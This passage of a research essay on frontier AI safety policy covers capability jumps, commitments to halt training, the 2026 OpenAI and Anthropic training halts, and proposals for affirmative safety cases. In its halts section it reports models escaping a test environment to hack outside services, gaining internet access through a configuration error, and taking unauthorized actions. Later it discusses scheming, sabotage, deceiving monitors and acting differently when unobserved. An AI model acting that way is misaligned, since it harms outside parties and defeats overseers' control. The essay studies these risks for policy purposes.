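ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift individual models' time horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error of that size is acceptable for forecasting the next few years, but it is a problem for an if-then commitment, which depends on how capable a particular model is.

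### Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described a leap in the ability to find and exploit software flaws. It gave the model to selected organisations so they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) checked the claim against the public evidence by combining about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index, which mostly measures exploitation, and comparing the model with the straight-line trend since early 2025.

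Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some early comparisons found the two models roughly equal because both scored close to the maximum on several benchmarks, and because some testers had used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview that was about as capable as GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave to its partners was much stronger. A company that had tested only the early checkpoint would have underestimated the finished model.

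The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a code library that other AI tools had already checked. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview mainly raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better.

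To compare the seven months with a safety margin, we can convert them into effective compute at the growth rates used earlier.

| Months ahead of trend | Jump at 9x growth a year | Jump at 35x growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (low end) | 1.7x | 2.4x |
| 7 (central estimate) | 3.6x | 8.0x |
| 13 (high end) | 11x | 47x |

Even the low end of the range exceeds the 1.5x that Anthropic's first timetable could accommodate. If testing were continuous and results were instant, a sixfold margin would cover the central estimate at the slower growth rate but not at the faster one.

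The conversion is crude because it assumes that hacking skill normally rises in step with effective compute, and it counts the whole lead as a jump. In *Claude Mythos #3*, TheZvi argued that the model was not a break in the trend given its larger size and the time that had passed, although the renewed ability to build larger models was effectively a break. If size explains much of the lead, tests spaced by compute would have happened sooner, and the jump between them would have been smaller than the table suggests. Tests scheduled by calendar date would not have happened any sooner.

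TheZvi also thought the model's hacking ability had crossed a threshold and become dangerous, and *5 Takes on Mythos* describes a dangerous threshold effect. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model on self-contained hacking puzzles and on simulated attacks that require a long chain of steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on the puzzles and significant improvement on the attacks. This pattern resembles the ten-step example. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of the simulated attacks from start to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Epoch AI had to leave this result out of its index because the index uses the average number of steps completed, which AISI had not published.

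### A jump or a faster trend

Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch AI's general index that includes internal tests. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above a trend line that had been rising by 13.6 points a year, so it was about five months ahead in general ability as well. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, was only one point above the line, so in April the Mythos Preview jump looked like a one-off.

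By November, it looked more like a lasting speed-up. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying internal data and interviewing employees. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Different choices of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of it.

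Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted the published points and found that a jump at Mythos fits quite well if the slope afterwards is also 1.63 times steeper. METR had argued only against a jump with no change in slope.

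A wider margin helps with a jump, but a lasting speed-up calls for more frequent tests and an earlier start on safeguards. If the pace of progress at Anthropic really has doubled, the company's example of 81-fold annual growth is no longer hypothetical.

Even careful reviewers may not be able to tell whether a trigger has been met. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed their early warning threshold.

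### What a smooth average can hide

According to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Epoch AI's general index combines 37 benchmarks. In a plain average of 37 tests, a 50-percentage-point jump on one test would raise the average by 1.4 points. The real index uses a more complicated formula, but a model could still become dangerous in one area while its overall score stayed close to the trend.

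Averaging over time can hide a jump too. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that GPT-4 led the index for longer than any other model. GPT-4 scored about 7 points more than GPT-3.5, released a year earlier. The next model to take the lead, almost a year after GPT-4, scored less than one point higher. A line through all three models shows moderate growth, but nearly all of it came with GPT-4. These are release dates, so a developer that tested checkpoints may have seen a more gradual rise.

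Epoch AI found that progress has accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so companies can train models by trial and error. Exploiting software is similar, since a computer can check whether an attack worked. Progress has been slower on tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that extrapolations from METR's benchmark give task lengths 33 times those OpenAI measured in its own work, and 41 times Google's. So another jump seems more likely in hacking than in coaching a novice through laboratory work, and a company might reasonably want a wider margin for hacking.

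That reasoning assumes that companies keep training models roughly as they do now. If someone finds a way to train on tasks without checkable answers, the skills that now lag could catch up quickly, and testers might be slow to notice. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are already getting harder to measure. There has been one clear change of training method since 2023, the move to reasoning models, and one case is too few to estimate how large the next jump could be.

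## Since 2023: commitments to halt a training run partway

When capabilities jump during a training run, testing checkpoints helps only if the developer is willing to stop the run. In 2023, METR asked developers to be ready to do so, and several companies wrote some version of that promise into their policies. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic halted some training for safety reasons, though incidents prompted these halts more than any test chosen in advance did.

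### What it takes to stop a run

Halting a training run is the easy part, because a developer can save a checkpoint at any point and later resume from it, losing only the work done since. A single run can also produce many checkpoints. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of the most capable models, mentions Pythia, a family of 16 public research models with 154 checkpoints each.

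An unfinished model is harder to test because it needs some fine-tuning before its abilities show. In 2025, Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, using the model's performance on data relevant to Anthropic's thresholds, such as code and science. This would give staff a running estimate between thorough tests, but Anthropic called it an open research question.

The developer also has to set the trigger in advance. By the time a worrying result comes in, the developer has spent months and a lot of money on the run, and its staff have strong reasons to explain the result away.

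Someone with the authority to stop the run then has to act quickly. In the earlier example of a 90-day run that ends with ten times its predecessor's effective compute, the model reaches 4x on day 36. If the decision takes a week, the model reaches 4.8x. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the main decisions about safeguards. The company promised to rehearse a pause in training and to warn its staff that one might happen.

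After the halt, the developer still has the weights and must protect them. It also needs a condition for resuming, or the halt will end as soon as someone becomes impatient.

### From METR's call to written clauses

In 2023, METR said that a good policy includes being ready to pause, and described what a pause might involve. If a developer could not protect a model with bioweapons capabilities from theft, it would secure the weights as well as it could and avoid developing more models like it. Some abilities, such as automating AI research, might need protections that depend on major scientific advances. For those, METR suggested a policy might commit to an indefinite pause.

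METR also proposed letting a developer continue if it thought its rivals' scaling was unacceptably dangerous and it had exhausted other ways of preventing it, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. This exception addresses the concern that only careful companies would stop, but it weakens the commitment most when rivals are moving fastest.

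Anthropic's first policy, published the same month, promised a pause and also required the company to define the tests for the next danger level before training past the trigger for the current one. This requirement is useful after a jump, because a model that has overshot one level may have reached the next, and checking for that requires tests.

The 2025 version was more precise about when to pause. If a model needed security that Anthropic could not yet provide, staff would monitor other models in pretraining and pause any that reached the first model's effective compute. Training could resume once Anthropic had put the security in place and established that it was sufficient. Safeguards against misuse by customers could wait, which is reasonable because customers do not yet have access to a model in pretraining.

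However, this clause compares the model in training with one that Anthropic has already found to need more security, so it applies only from the second such model onward, and ordinary testing has to catch the first. If a jump in capability takes the first model over the threshold between tests, its weights already exist, and Anthropic can only isolate or delete them. Anthropic expected to rarely need its stricter measures, because interim protections would usually be available.

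OpenAI's 2025 framework requires a halt only at the "Critical" level, which covers abilities that could open a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent. METR quotes the instruction to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this would let OpenAI resume once it had specified the safeguards, even if nobody had built them. But the framework also requires safeguards during development that sufficiently reduce the risk, so the two requirements should probably be read together. OpenAI left the Critical standard to be written later, so if a model jumped to that level, staff would have to work out what protection was adequate while the run was paused.

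### How firm the promises were

SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies on whether they had a clear policy to put development on hold when they could not achieve the required safeguards. No company scored above 50 percent.

| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 50% | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI |
| 25% | G42, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Magic |
| 10% | Google DeepMind, Naver |
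| 0% | Cohere |

Even the top four had large gaps. Meta would stop only if its model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so it might not stop for a dangerous model if other tools offered the same help. xAI wrote that it "may" temporarily shut down a system if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". OpenAI did not address withdrawing a model already in use.

METR credited eight companies with conditions for halting development. They include Google DeepMind, which SaferAI scored at 10 percent, but not xAI, which tied for SaferAI's top score. The Google DeepMind passage that METR cites gives examples of when the company would consider a risk acceptable for further development. Readers are left to infer that development would otherwise stop. If two careful groups disagree about which companies have promised to halt development, outsiders will struggle to establish that a company has broken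 its promise.

The scores cover written policies, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest. The European Union's Code of Practice has firmer written terms. According to METR, signatories agree to continue development only if they have determined that the risks are acceptable. They must also act if they can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, which could include halting before they reach a threshold.

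### Stopping when the forecast fails

*Certified Safe* proposes a different kind of trigger, based on unexpected test scores. Before a large run, the developer would give a regulator a forecast of the model's test scores at various checkpoints, with a tolerance range around each. If a checkpoint fell outside its range, the developer would have to revise its later forecasts. If the new forecasts pointed to a much more capable final model than expected, the developer would have to strengthen its safety and security measures. The regulator's board could also pause the run in extreme cases, or if it would probably not have approved the run based on the new forecasts.

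This approach works well for sudden jumps in capability. Suppose a developer has set its trigger at a score of 60 percent and forecasts that a checkpoint will score 20 percent, give or take 15 points. The checkpoint scores 45 percent. That is below the ordinary trigger, but the forecast has failed badly, so the developer has reason to pause and investigate even though the model may still be well short of the threshold. Training can resume without an explanation for the surprise, which the proposal concedes may be impossible to find. The developer can instead regain confidence by showing that its revised forecasts hold.

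*Certified Safe* gives the extreme example of a model that is already state of the art a third of the way through training, with substantial improvement still to come. This might be less extreme than it sounds, because a run that will end with ten times its predecessor's effective compute already has 3.3 times as much after a third of the run. Unfinished models may do worse than their compute suggests, but a developer could easily expect such a model to lead the field by then. A departure from the developer's forecast is therefore a better signal to halt than a lead over existing models.

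The tolerance range is hard to choose. Earlier studies found that individual skills are much harder to predict than averages, so narrow ranges would produce many false alarms. The proposal would accept wide ranges for very novel models, but those are also the models most likely to jump in capability. It gives developers a reason to forecast honestly, since a forecast that is too high requires expensive security from the start and one that is too low risks a pause. But a very wide range would let a developer avoid the pause, unless the regulator also made the developer pay for security sufficient for the top of the range.

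### The halts of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response. OpenAI first stopped running its most capable models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In mid-August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff used smaller runs to study the model's behavior and check the safeguards.

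The hack was only one of the reasons. OpenAI also had preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached OpenAI's Critical level for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested the slowdown might be the first public example of a leading lab slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. It is also the closest known case to the halt in OpenAI's framework. But some Astra training continued under the strictest new controls, and it is hard to tell whether the threshold alone would have led OpenAI to stop anything.

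The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI halted training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training resumed on October 1, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). By then, OpenAI had tightened security and barred internet access during training of its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The controls introduced in August were supposed to isolate high-risk work from the internet. Either they were too weak or they did not yet cover everything, so OpenAI had probably restarted some work too early.

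Anthropic's halt was narrower. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that, after three incidents it disclosed in July, Anthropic paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (the practice tasks models train on) for several weeks. The pause applied to models it had not yet released. By September, most of this training had restarted, but some high-risk environments still needed manual review or better monitoring. Anthropic also paused some hacking tests, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes moving the high-risk ones to stronger isolation before restarting them.

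These halts show that leading companies can stop part of their training and start it again. They are weaker evidence that triggers fixed in advance would work. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed. No developer appears to have stopped a pretraining run because a checkpoint reached a preset trigger. Anthropic did delay a pretraining run in November 2026, but the run had not yet begun.

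OpenAI has since added a faster kind of trigger, based on what a model does. Automated monitors check for signs of unauthorized access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. If they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. This puts the burden of proof in the right place, since the teams are expected to pause if they are uncertain. But the monitors respond only to misbehavior, so they might never flag a model that has become able to coach a bioweapons novice without anyone noticing.

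### Which jumps a halt can catch

A halt is most useful when a model's abilities jump partway through a run. If a dangerous ability appears on day 40 of 90 and staff run a quick test every few days, they can catch it and stop the run before most of the remaining seven weeks of training. This can keep the model from getting further past the threshold while they work on security, though it cannot undo the jump.

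A commitment to halt partway also helps with many jumps in ability between generations. A new model starts with almost no ability and passes its predecessor's level during training. If a better architecture makes it learn much faster, the early checkpoints will probably show this while most of the run is still ahead. A developer that tests only finished models would find out much later.

Gains that appear after pretraining are a bigger problem. Anthropic's 2025 pause clause covered only pretraining, but the known halts of 2026 mainly affected reinforcement learning, which comes later. *Certified Safe* handles this better because it counts all fine-tuning as part of training and calls for some fine-tuning of checkpoints before testing. It would still have missed a gain like the one from Naptime, because there the new scaffolding made an existing model far better at hacking when the developer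 had no training run left to stop.

Halting a single run does little against a lasting speed-up unless the company also restricts the models it already uses for research, because those models can keep accelerating the work that leads to the next run. OpenAI's September halt also covered internal use of its most advanced models, according to KSL.

A halted model also still exists and could be stolen. When Anthropic judged whether a model was safely below a threshold, it allowed for the possibility that someone would steal the model and improve it over the following months. A thief who took a checkpoint from a halted run could likewise improve it or continue training it. So a halt protects against theft only if the company can secure the weights it already has. If the danger comes from the model's own behavior, it depends on whether the model is running, so pausing training achieves little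 if staff keep testing the model in an environment with a path to the internet.

### What a halt costs

If a training run costs *C* and lasts *T* days, a halt of *d* days with the machines standing idle wastes about

*C* × *d* / *T*.

Developers rarely publish the cost of their runs, so the table uses as an illustration a 2024 projection, cited in *Certified Safe*, that a single run would cost $1 billion by 2027. For a 90-day run, each idle day would cost about $11 million. The third column assumes the company recovers 80 percent of the machines' value by using them to serve customers or run other experiments. The last column gives the growth in a rival's effective compute during the halt, at the 9x and 35x annual rates used earlier.

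| Length of halt | Cost if machines stand idle | Cost if 80% of the value is recovered | Rival's growth meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | $122 million | $24 million | 1.07x to 1.11x |
| 14 days | $156 million | $31 million | 1.09x to 1.15x |
| 30 days | $333 million | $67 million | 1.20x to 1.34x |
| 90 days | $1 billion | $200 million | 1.7x to 2.4x |

The first two rows match the lengths of OpenAI's September and August halts, but not their actual costs, which OpenAI has not broken down. Recovering 80 percent may be optimistic, since a company cannot always find other work for a training cluster at short notice. But OpenAI kept smaller training runs and tests going in August, so at least some of its machines stayed in use.

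Pausing the run for every month-long test would waste up to a third of the run's cost each time, so a developer has good reason to pause for a thorough test only when a quick one gives a worrying result. False alarms are still expensive, and after two or three, a company may start to distrust its own trigger.

Idle machines are only part of the cost. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated that monitoring takes about 20 percent of the computing used to run the monitored models. If those models accounted for half the cost of a $1 billion run, the company would pay $100 million for monitoring on every such run, about as much as nine idle days. Axios reports that Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each team had to meet set security criteria before returning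 to its old job.

The last column of the table may matter most to a company whose rivals keep training. In a two-week halt, it would lose little of its lead. Over three months, a rival's effective compute could double, and at the 81-fold annual rate in Anthropic's example, it would nearly triple. Companies had already left themselves ways to avoid such a long halt. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to consider weaker safeguards if another developer had built equally dangerous models without comparable protection. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if its rivals did not. It still halted some training that summer, but only for weeks, and safeguards that a company has not prepared in advance can take a year to build.

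## Since 2024: requiring a case that the model is safe

The halts of 2026 mostly began after something had visibly gone wrong, but a jump in capability may give no visible warning. If the tests are too easy or measure the wrong skill, they miss it, and under an ordinary trigger the developer carries on. Since 2024, researchers have proposed reversing that default. Under affirmative safety, a developer may not proceed until it has shown that its model is safe enough, and a clean test result is only part of what it has to show.

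### When the tests find nothing

The demand that developers show their models are safe is slightly older than the proposals. In a 2023 forum discussion of Anthropic's first policy, one commenter objected that this kind of policy lets companies keep scaling until someone finds clear and imminent danger. The commenter argued that if governments copied it into law, auditors might have to prove that a company's safeguards were insufficient, the opposite of what other high-risk industries expect. The commenter wanted METR to say publicly that developers owe affirmative evidence of safety, and that failing to find dangerous abilities in tests is not enough.

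Suppose, as an illustration, that staff think there is a 10 percent chance that a new model can coach a bioweapons novice. Their test never gives a false alarm, but it would miss the ability 30 percent of the time. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the model has the ability falls to about 3 percent. Under a danger trigger, the developer may continue, but if the rule is that the chance must be below 1 percent, it may not continue without a test that misses the ability no more than about 9 percent of the time.

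If the model comes from a new training method, staff might start from a 30 percent chance that it has the ability because they no longer trust the old trend. The same clean result would then leave an 11 percent chance, and the developer would need a test that misses the ability only about 2 percent of the time to meet the affirmative rule. The danger trigger gives the same result as before, but the affirmative rule becomes stricter because staff are less sure, which is useful when a jump is possible. This depends on staff admitting their doubt, because a developer that still believes the old trend will write an equally confident case for the new model.

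Another participant in the 2023 discussion agreed that developers should probably carry the burden of proof, but thought the rule could be circular, because getting evidence that a larger model is safe might require training it, which the rule forbids until the evidence exists.

One partial solution is to ask for the evidence in stages. In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, Pistillo (2025) proposes that companies make safety cases at several milestones in development and deployment, and choose their safeguards based on how much confidence each case supports. Pistillo also calls for a standard list of precursory capabilities, the skills a model must have to carry out a given dangerous act. If a skill really is necessary, its absence is good evidence of safety even in a model whose other capabilities have jumped, though the developer would still have to test every new model for it.

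### What the developer has to show

In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) turned the demand into a plan for regulation. A regulator would name the categories of risk and set an acceptable probability for each, and developers would have to show that their activities keep each risk below its limit. The illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons, the same for a widespread loss of control, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. The plan follows practice in industries such as nuclear power, where the designers of a US reactor must show an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years.

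Reactor engineers can build up such a figure from parts whose failures they have studied for decades, but AI developers have nothing comparable. A developer relying on trials alone would need about 300,000 consecutive attempts without a failure to show, with 95 percent confidence, that failures happen less than once in 100,000 attempts. The trials would also have to resemble real use, and they would provide little evidence about the next model if the developer had changed the training method.

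Wasil and colleagues therefore ask for several kinds of evidence. Some comes from the model's outputs, including its responses to people who try to make it misbehave. Developers might also need evidence from inside the model, for example to distinguish between models that behave identically in a test when some of them would ignore instructions whenever they inferred that nobody was paying attention. A developer could also offer proofs about the training process, or evidence about its security and emergency planning. In 2024, research on model internals had not yet produced findings that would meaningfully strengthen the case that a model is safe.

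Their plan also treats poor understanding as a risk in itself. They quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the Challenger space shuttle, whose engineers had seen unexpected erosion on earlier flights. Feynman regarded the erosion as a warning, and thought that those flights landing safely did not guarantee that later ones would. By the same reasoning, a jump in test scores that nobody can explain would count against a developer even if the model were still well below every threshold.

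### The parts of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. The reviewer starts from the assumption that it is unsafe. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a case into four parts and sketch one for a hypothetical model:

- scope: the model took 10^26 operations to pretrain, anyone with a free account can use it, and an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to staff;
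- objective: the chance that it causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below 1 in 10 million a year;
- argument: the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried, because it has not crossed any of a list of capability red lines;
- evidence: test results, consultations with experts, reports from outside attackers, and a forecast of how much later improvements could add.

A case must also justify the red lines themselves. Showing that a company followed its own policy is not enough, because the policy's thresholds may be in the wrong place.

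The scope of the case matters most when capabilities jump. The sketch allows for a year of expected gains from scaffolding and prompting, and for further training with more than 10 percent of the original compute. Once the model passes these buffers, the developer must prepare a new case. A large enough jump will exceed them, as it would any safety margin. A developer relying on an ordinary margin could then continue until a test triggered the commitment. But once a safety case lapses, the developer no longer has grounds to continue, although someone still has to notice the lapse.

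### Two cases after the same jump

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments that a model is safe into four categories, the first being that it is totally unable to cause a catastrophe. For models too capable for that argument, Buhl and colleagues suggest that developers could argue that effective safeguards are in place, or that the model will not use its abilities to do serious harm.

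A jump in capability can invalidate these arguments, as the earlier example of a novice who needs 100 correct steps shows. When the model's advice is wrong at 4 percent of steps, fewer than 2 attempts in 100 succeed, so the developer can argue inability if the threshold is 10 percent. The next model halves the error rate, and 13 attempts in 100 succeed. The argument's central claim is now false, so gathering more evidence would not help the developer.

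Suppose the developer had argued from safeguards instead. Refusals and filters stop most people who ask for this kind of help, but a share *L* of determined users get past them. If a fraction *s* of novices would succeed with full help, about *s* × *L* succeed overall. With a threshold of *t*, the case holds as long as

*L* ≤ *t* / *s*.

The table applies this to the 10 percent threshold.

| Steps with wrong advice | Novices who succeed with full help | Largest share of users who may get past the safeguards |
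|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.7% | 100% |
| 2% | 13% | 75% |
| 1% | 37% | 27% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 17% |
| 0% | 100% | 10% |

If the developer has shown that no more than 10 percent of determined users get through, its case holds after a jump of any size on this scale, provided the safeguards work as well on the new model as on the old. They might work less well, because a more capable model could follow a request in a private code that its predecessor could not read, and the filters might miss both the request and the answer. If the share of users who get through rose to 20 percent while the error rate fell to 0.5 percent, 12 attempts in 100 would succeed and this case would fail too.

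A safeguards case therefore still holds after a jump only if the developer tested the safeguards against something stronger than the model it expected. This seems feasible up to a point for misuse, because staff could run the filters on answers by human experts that would be better than anything the current model can produce. Such testing is harder when the model works against its developers, because the safeguards would have to hold against a system that may be better at deception than the people who test them.

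Security can also depend on an inability argument. Anthropic's 2025 standard for protecting model weights left out state-sponsored thieves who target the company specifically, because further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully add to such groups' ability to do harm. If a model jumped past two thresholds at once, that would be false, and the standard would leave out thieves it needed to cover. Anthropic therefore required a follow-up test for the next threshold, but the test could reveal the security gap only after the model existed.

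### Anthropic and the grey zone

Anthropic's 2025 policy applied a limited version of this burden. A model counted as past a threshold unless staff could show that it was far enough below. They had to map the likely ways someone could use it to cause a catastrophe and find strong evidence that it lacked the necessary skills. They also had to try to draw those skills out with the resources of a realistic attacker, using versions of the model not trained to refuse. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether the written case was good enough, and shared it with the board before any release. But this meant the case was judged by the same people who would face the consequences if it failed.

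For AI research, the policy allowed a simpler inability argument. Anthropic would treat a model as safely below the thresholds if the model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Judging by the time horizons that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, Anthropic could probably no longer make this argument by early 2026.

In May 2025, Anthropic activated AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stronger set of safeguards against misuse and theft of the weights, because it no longer felt able to argue convincingly that the danger was small. Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic and later led the drafting of its third policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that more than nine months later the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite significant effort that included a well-funded randomized trial.

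A trigger that required proof of danger would have let Anthropic run the model without the stronger safeguards while it could not tell whether the model was dangerous. Perhaps no harm would have resulted. But the company had the safeguards in place during that period, which is what affirmative safety is supposed to achieve, and it did not stop development.

Karnofsky thinks there could be a vast "grey zone" in which a company can show neither that risk is low nor that it is high. Under METR's 2023 proposal, a company forced to continue by its rivals would announce that its own scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to picture a single line that would be early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough for a public alarm to succeed. A company that paused on its own in the grey zone would mostly look as if it were raising a false alarm.

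Another advantage of ASL-3 was that Anthropic could build the safeguards. The next levels seemed to require protecting the weights from state-backed programs, and the company's leaders saw a reasonable probability that models would cross those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready in time without pausing or nearly pausing, potentially for years. This put "an enormous amount of pressure" on staff to find that models lacked the relevant abilities. Karnofsky does not think they made unreasonable decisions, but a rule requiring an affirmative case for safety becomes less reliable when a company writes its own case and would be delayed by years if the case failed.

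Writing the case still had some value. Anthropic published a report on why its ASL-3 safeguards were adequate. Karnofsky says that staff considering an exemption or a weaker filter often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

### Strong arguments and Risk Reports

In the third version of its policy, first issued in February 2026, Anthropic asks for arguments instead of fixed safety levels. In the July text, it recommends that if a model can help novices make chemical or biological weapons, its developer make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

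Another recommendation covers models that people rely on heavily and that could sabotage important work, for example by manipulating how a company trains their successors. The developer should argue that these models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely. At first the argument can rest on what the models cannot do. As they improve, it will probably also need monitoring, restrictions on their access, and evidence that they have no tendency to deceive. Once AI can automate research, the developer must consider that the models may have tampered with the evidence.

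This wording works better for an unfamiliar kind of jump than a list of safeguards designed for the old kind, but it is very loose. Anthropic sets no probability threshold for a strong argument and acknowledges that companies may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. It would like third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. Anthropic recommends the strictest standards for the whole industry but does not promise to meet them alone.

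Anthropic does promise to publish Risk Reports. Each one sets out the threats the company considered, what its models can do, how well the safeguards work, and how much risk remains. The reports must cover some models that only staff use, including any that carry out large-scale research without supervision. Anthropic must also explain why the benefits justify the risks.

Unlike a safety case, a Risk Report does not have to conclude that the models meet a standard. Karnofsky argues that this makes honesty easier, since a company that finds a high risk no longer triggers an excessive penalty against itself. The argument is reasonable, but a report of high risk also does not automatically stop anything. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide what to do. The board and an oversight trust must also approve the report if the decision to go ahead depends heavily on the claim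 that other companies' models make Anthropic's contribution to the risk relatively small.

Outside reviewers can disagree, as METR did over whether the July 2026 models had crossed an early warning threshold. However, Anthropic only has to get such a review if the trust asks for one, or if Anthropic concludes that a model has reached its threshold for automated AI research and the public report leaves out important information. Reviewers then have 30 days to comment. If capabilities jump soon after one report, outside reviewers might not assess the jump for months.

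### Whether anyone could make the case in time

Ryan Greenblatt gives companies a less than 20 percent chance of making a high-assurance safety case if, within four years, they build AI that outperforms top human experts. The illustrative standard for such a case is a total existential risk of less than 0.25 percent over the company's lifetime.

One obstacle is security against the most capable states. Another is scheming, in which a model hides aims its developers did not intend. Even if the evidence were unusually favorable, Greenblatt might still put the chance of scheming at 3 percent. The developer would then have to cut the risk by another factor of 12, perhaps with monitoring and restrictions that would contain a scheming model. Greenblatt thinks there is about a 40 percent chance that developers could not achieve even a tenfold reduction this way without too great a burden.

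Greenblatt estimates that, on optimistic assumptions, earlier AI systems could add about six years' worth of safety research before the more powerful system arrives. But five of those years would come from systems that already make research ten times faster, and developers would need a case that those systems were not sabotaging the work. The more AI speeds up AI research, the less time developers have to make that case, and the more of the safety research depends on it.

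A looser standard, such as allowing a 5 percent risk, would be easier to meet, though Greenblatt thinks it would still require security that is unlikely to be ready in time. It might also change little. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?* quotes Greenblatt as expecting effects on company behavior to be "relatively small, especially for relatively less responsible companies". Greenblatt expects companies to continue without a case, because waiting for one could take many years and ruin them, and would often prefer that a more careful company keep competing.

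A supporter of affirmative safety could accept nearly all of this and still think the rule is right, because nobody should build such a system until someone can show that it is safe. The disagreement is over whether anyone would enforce the rule.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. If companies were required to make one, auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgments while under heavy pressure to let AI progress continue. Westover expects that companies would go on taking the same risks, but with auditors' approval.

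Anthropic's record partly supports this. In 2025, when it could not show that the risk was low, it added safeguards it could build. But it rewrote the policy when it foresaw thresholds whose safeguards it could not build in time. An outside auditor with legal powers might be firmer, but would face the same lack of agreed methods.

Westover's other main objection is that a rule about releases takes effect too late. Stopping may take longer than expected, and by the time a company fails to make its case, it may already have a model or a training method worth stealing. An unexpected pause leaves little time for international agreements. The rule might also discourage companies from running hacking tests and other tasks in which a model could misbehave, leaving everyone less informed.

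Much of this applies only to cases that companies make just before release. Wasil and colleagues also want evidence about development, including security. Buhl and colleagues note that a safety case could inform the decision to begin a training run. But nobody can test a model before training it, so an early case must rely on forecasts, which are wrong when progress jumps. Westover would rather restrict how much computing power companies may use for AI research, which doesn't require judging whether a particular model is safe.

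### Whether reviewers could tell a good case from a bad one

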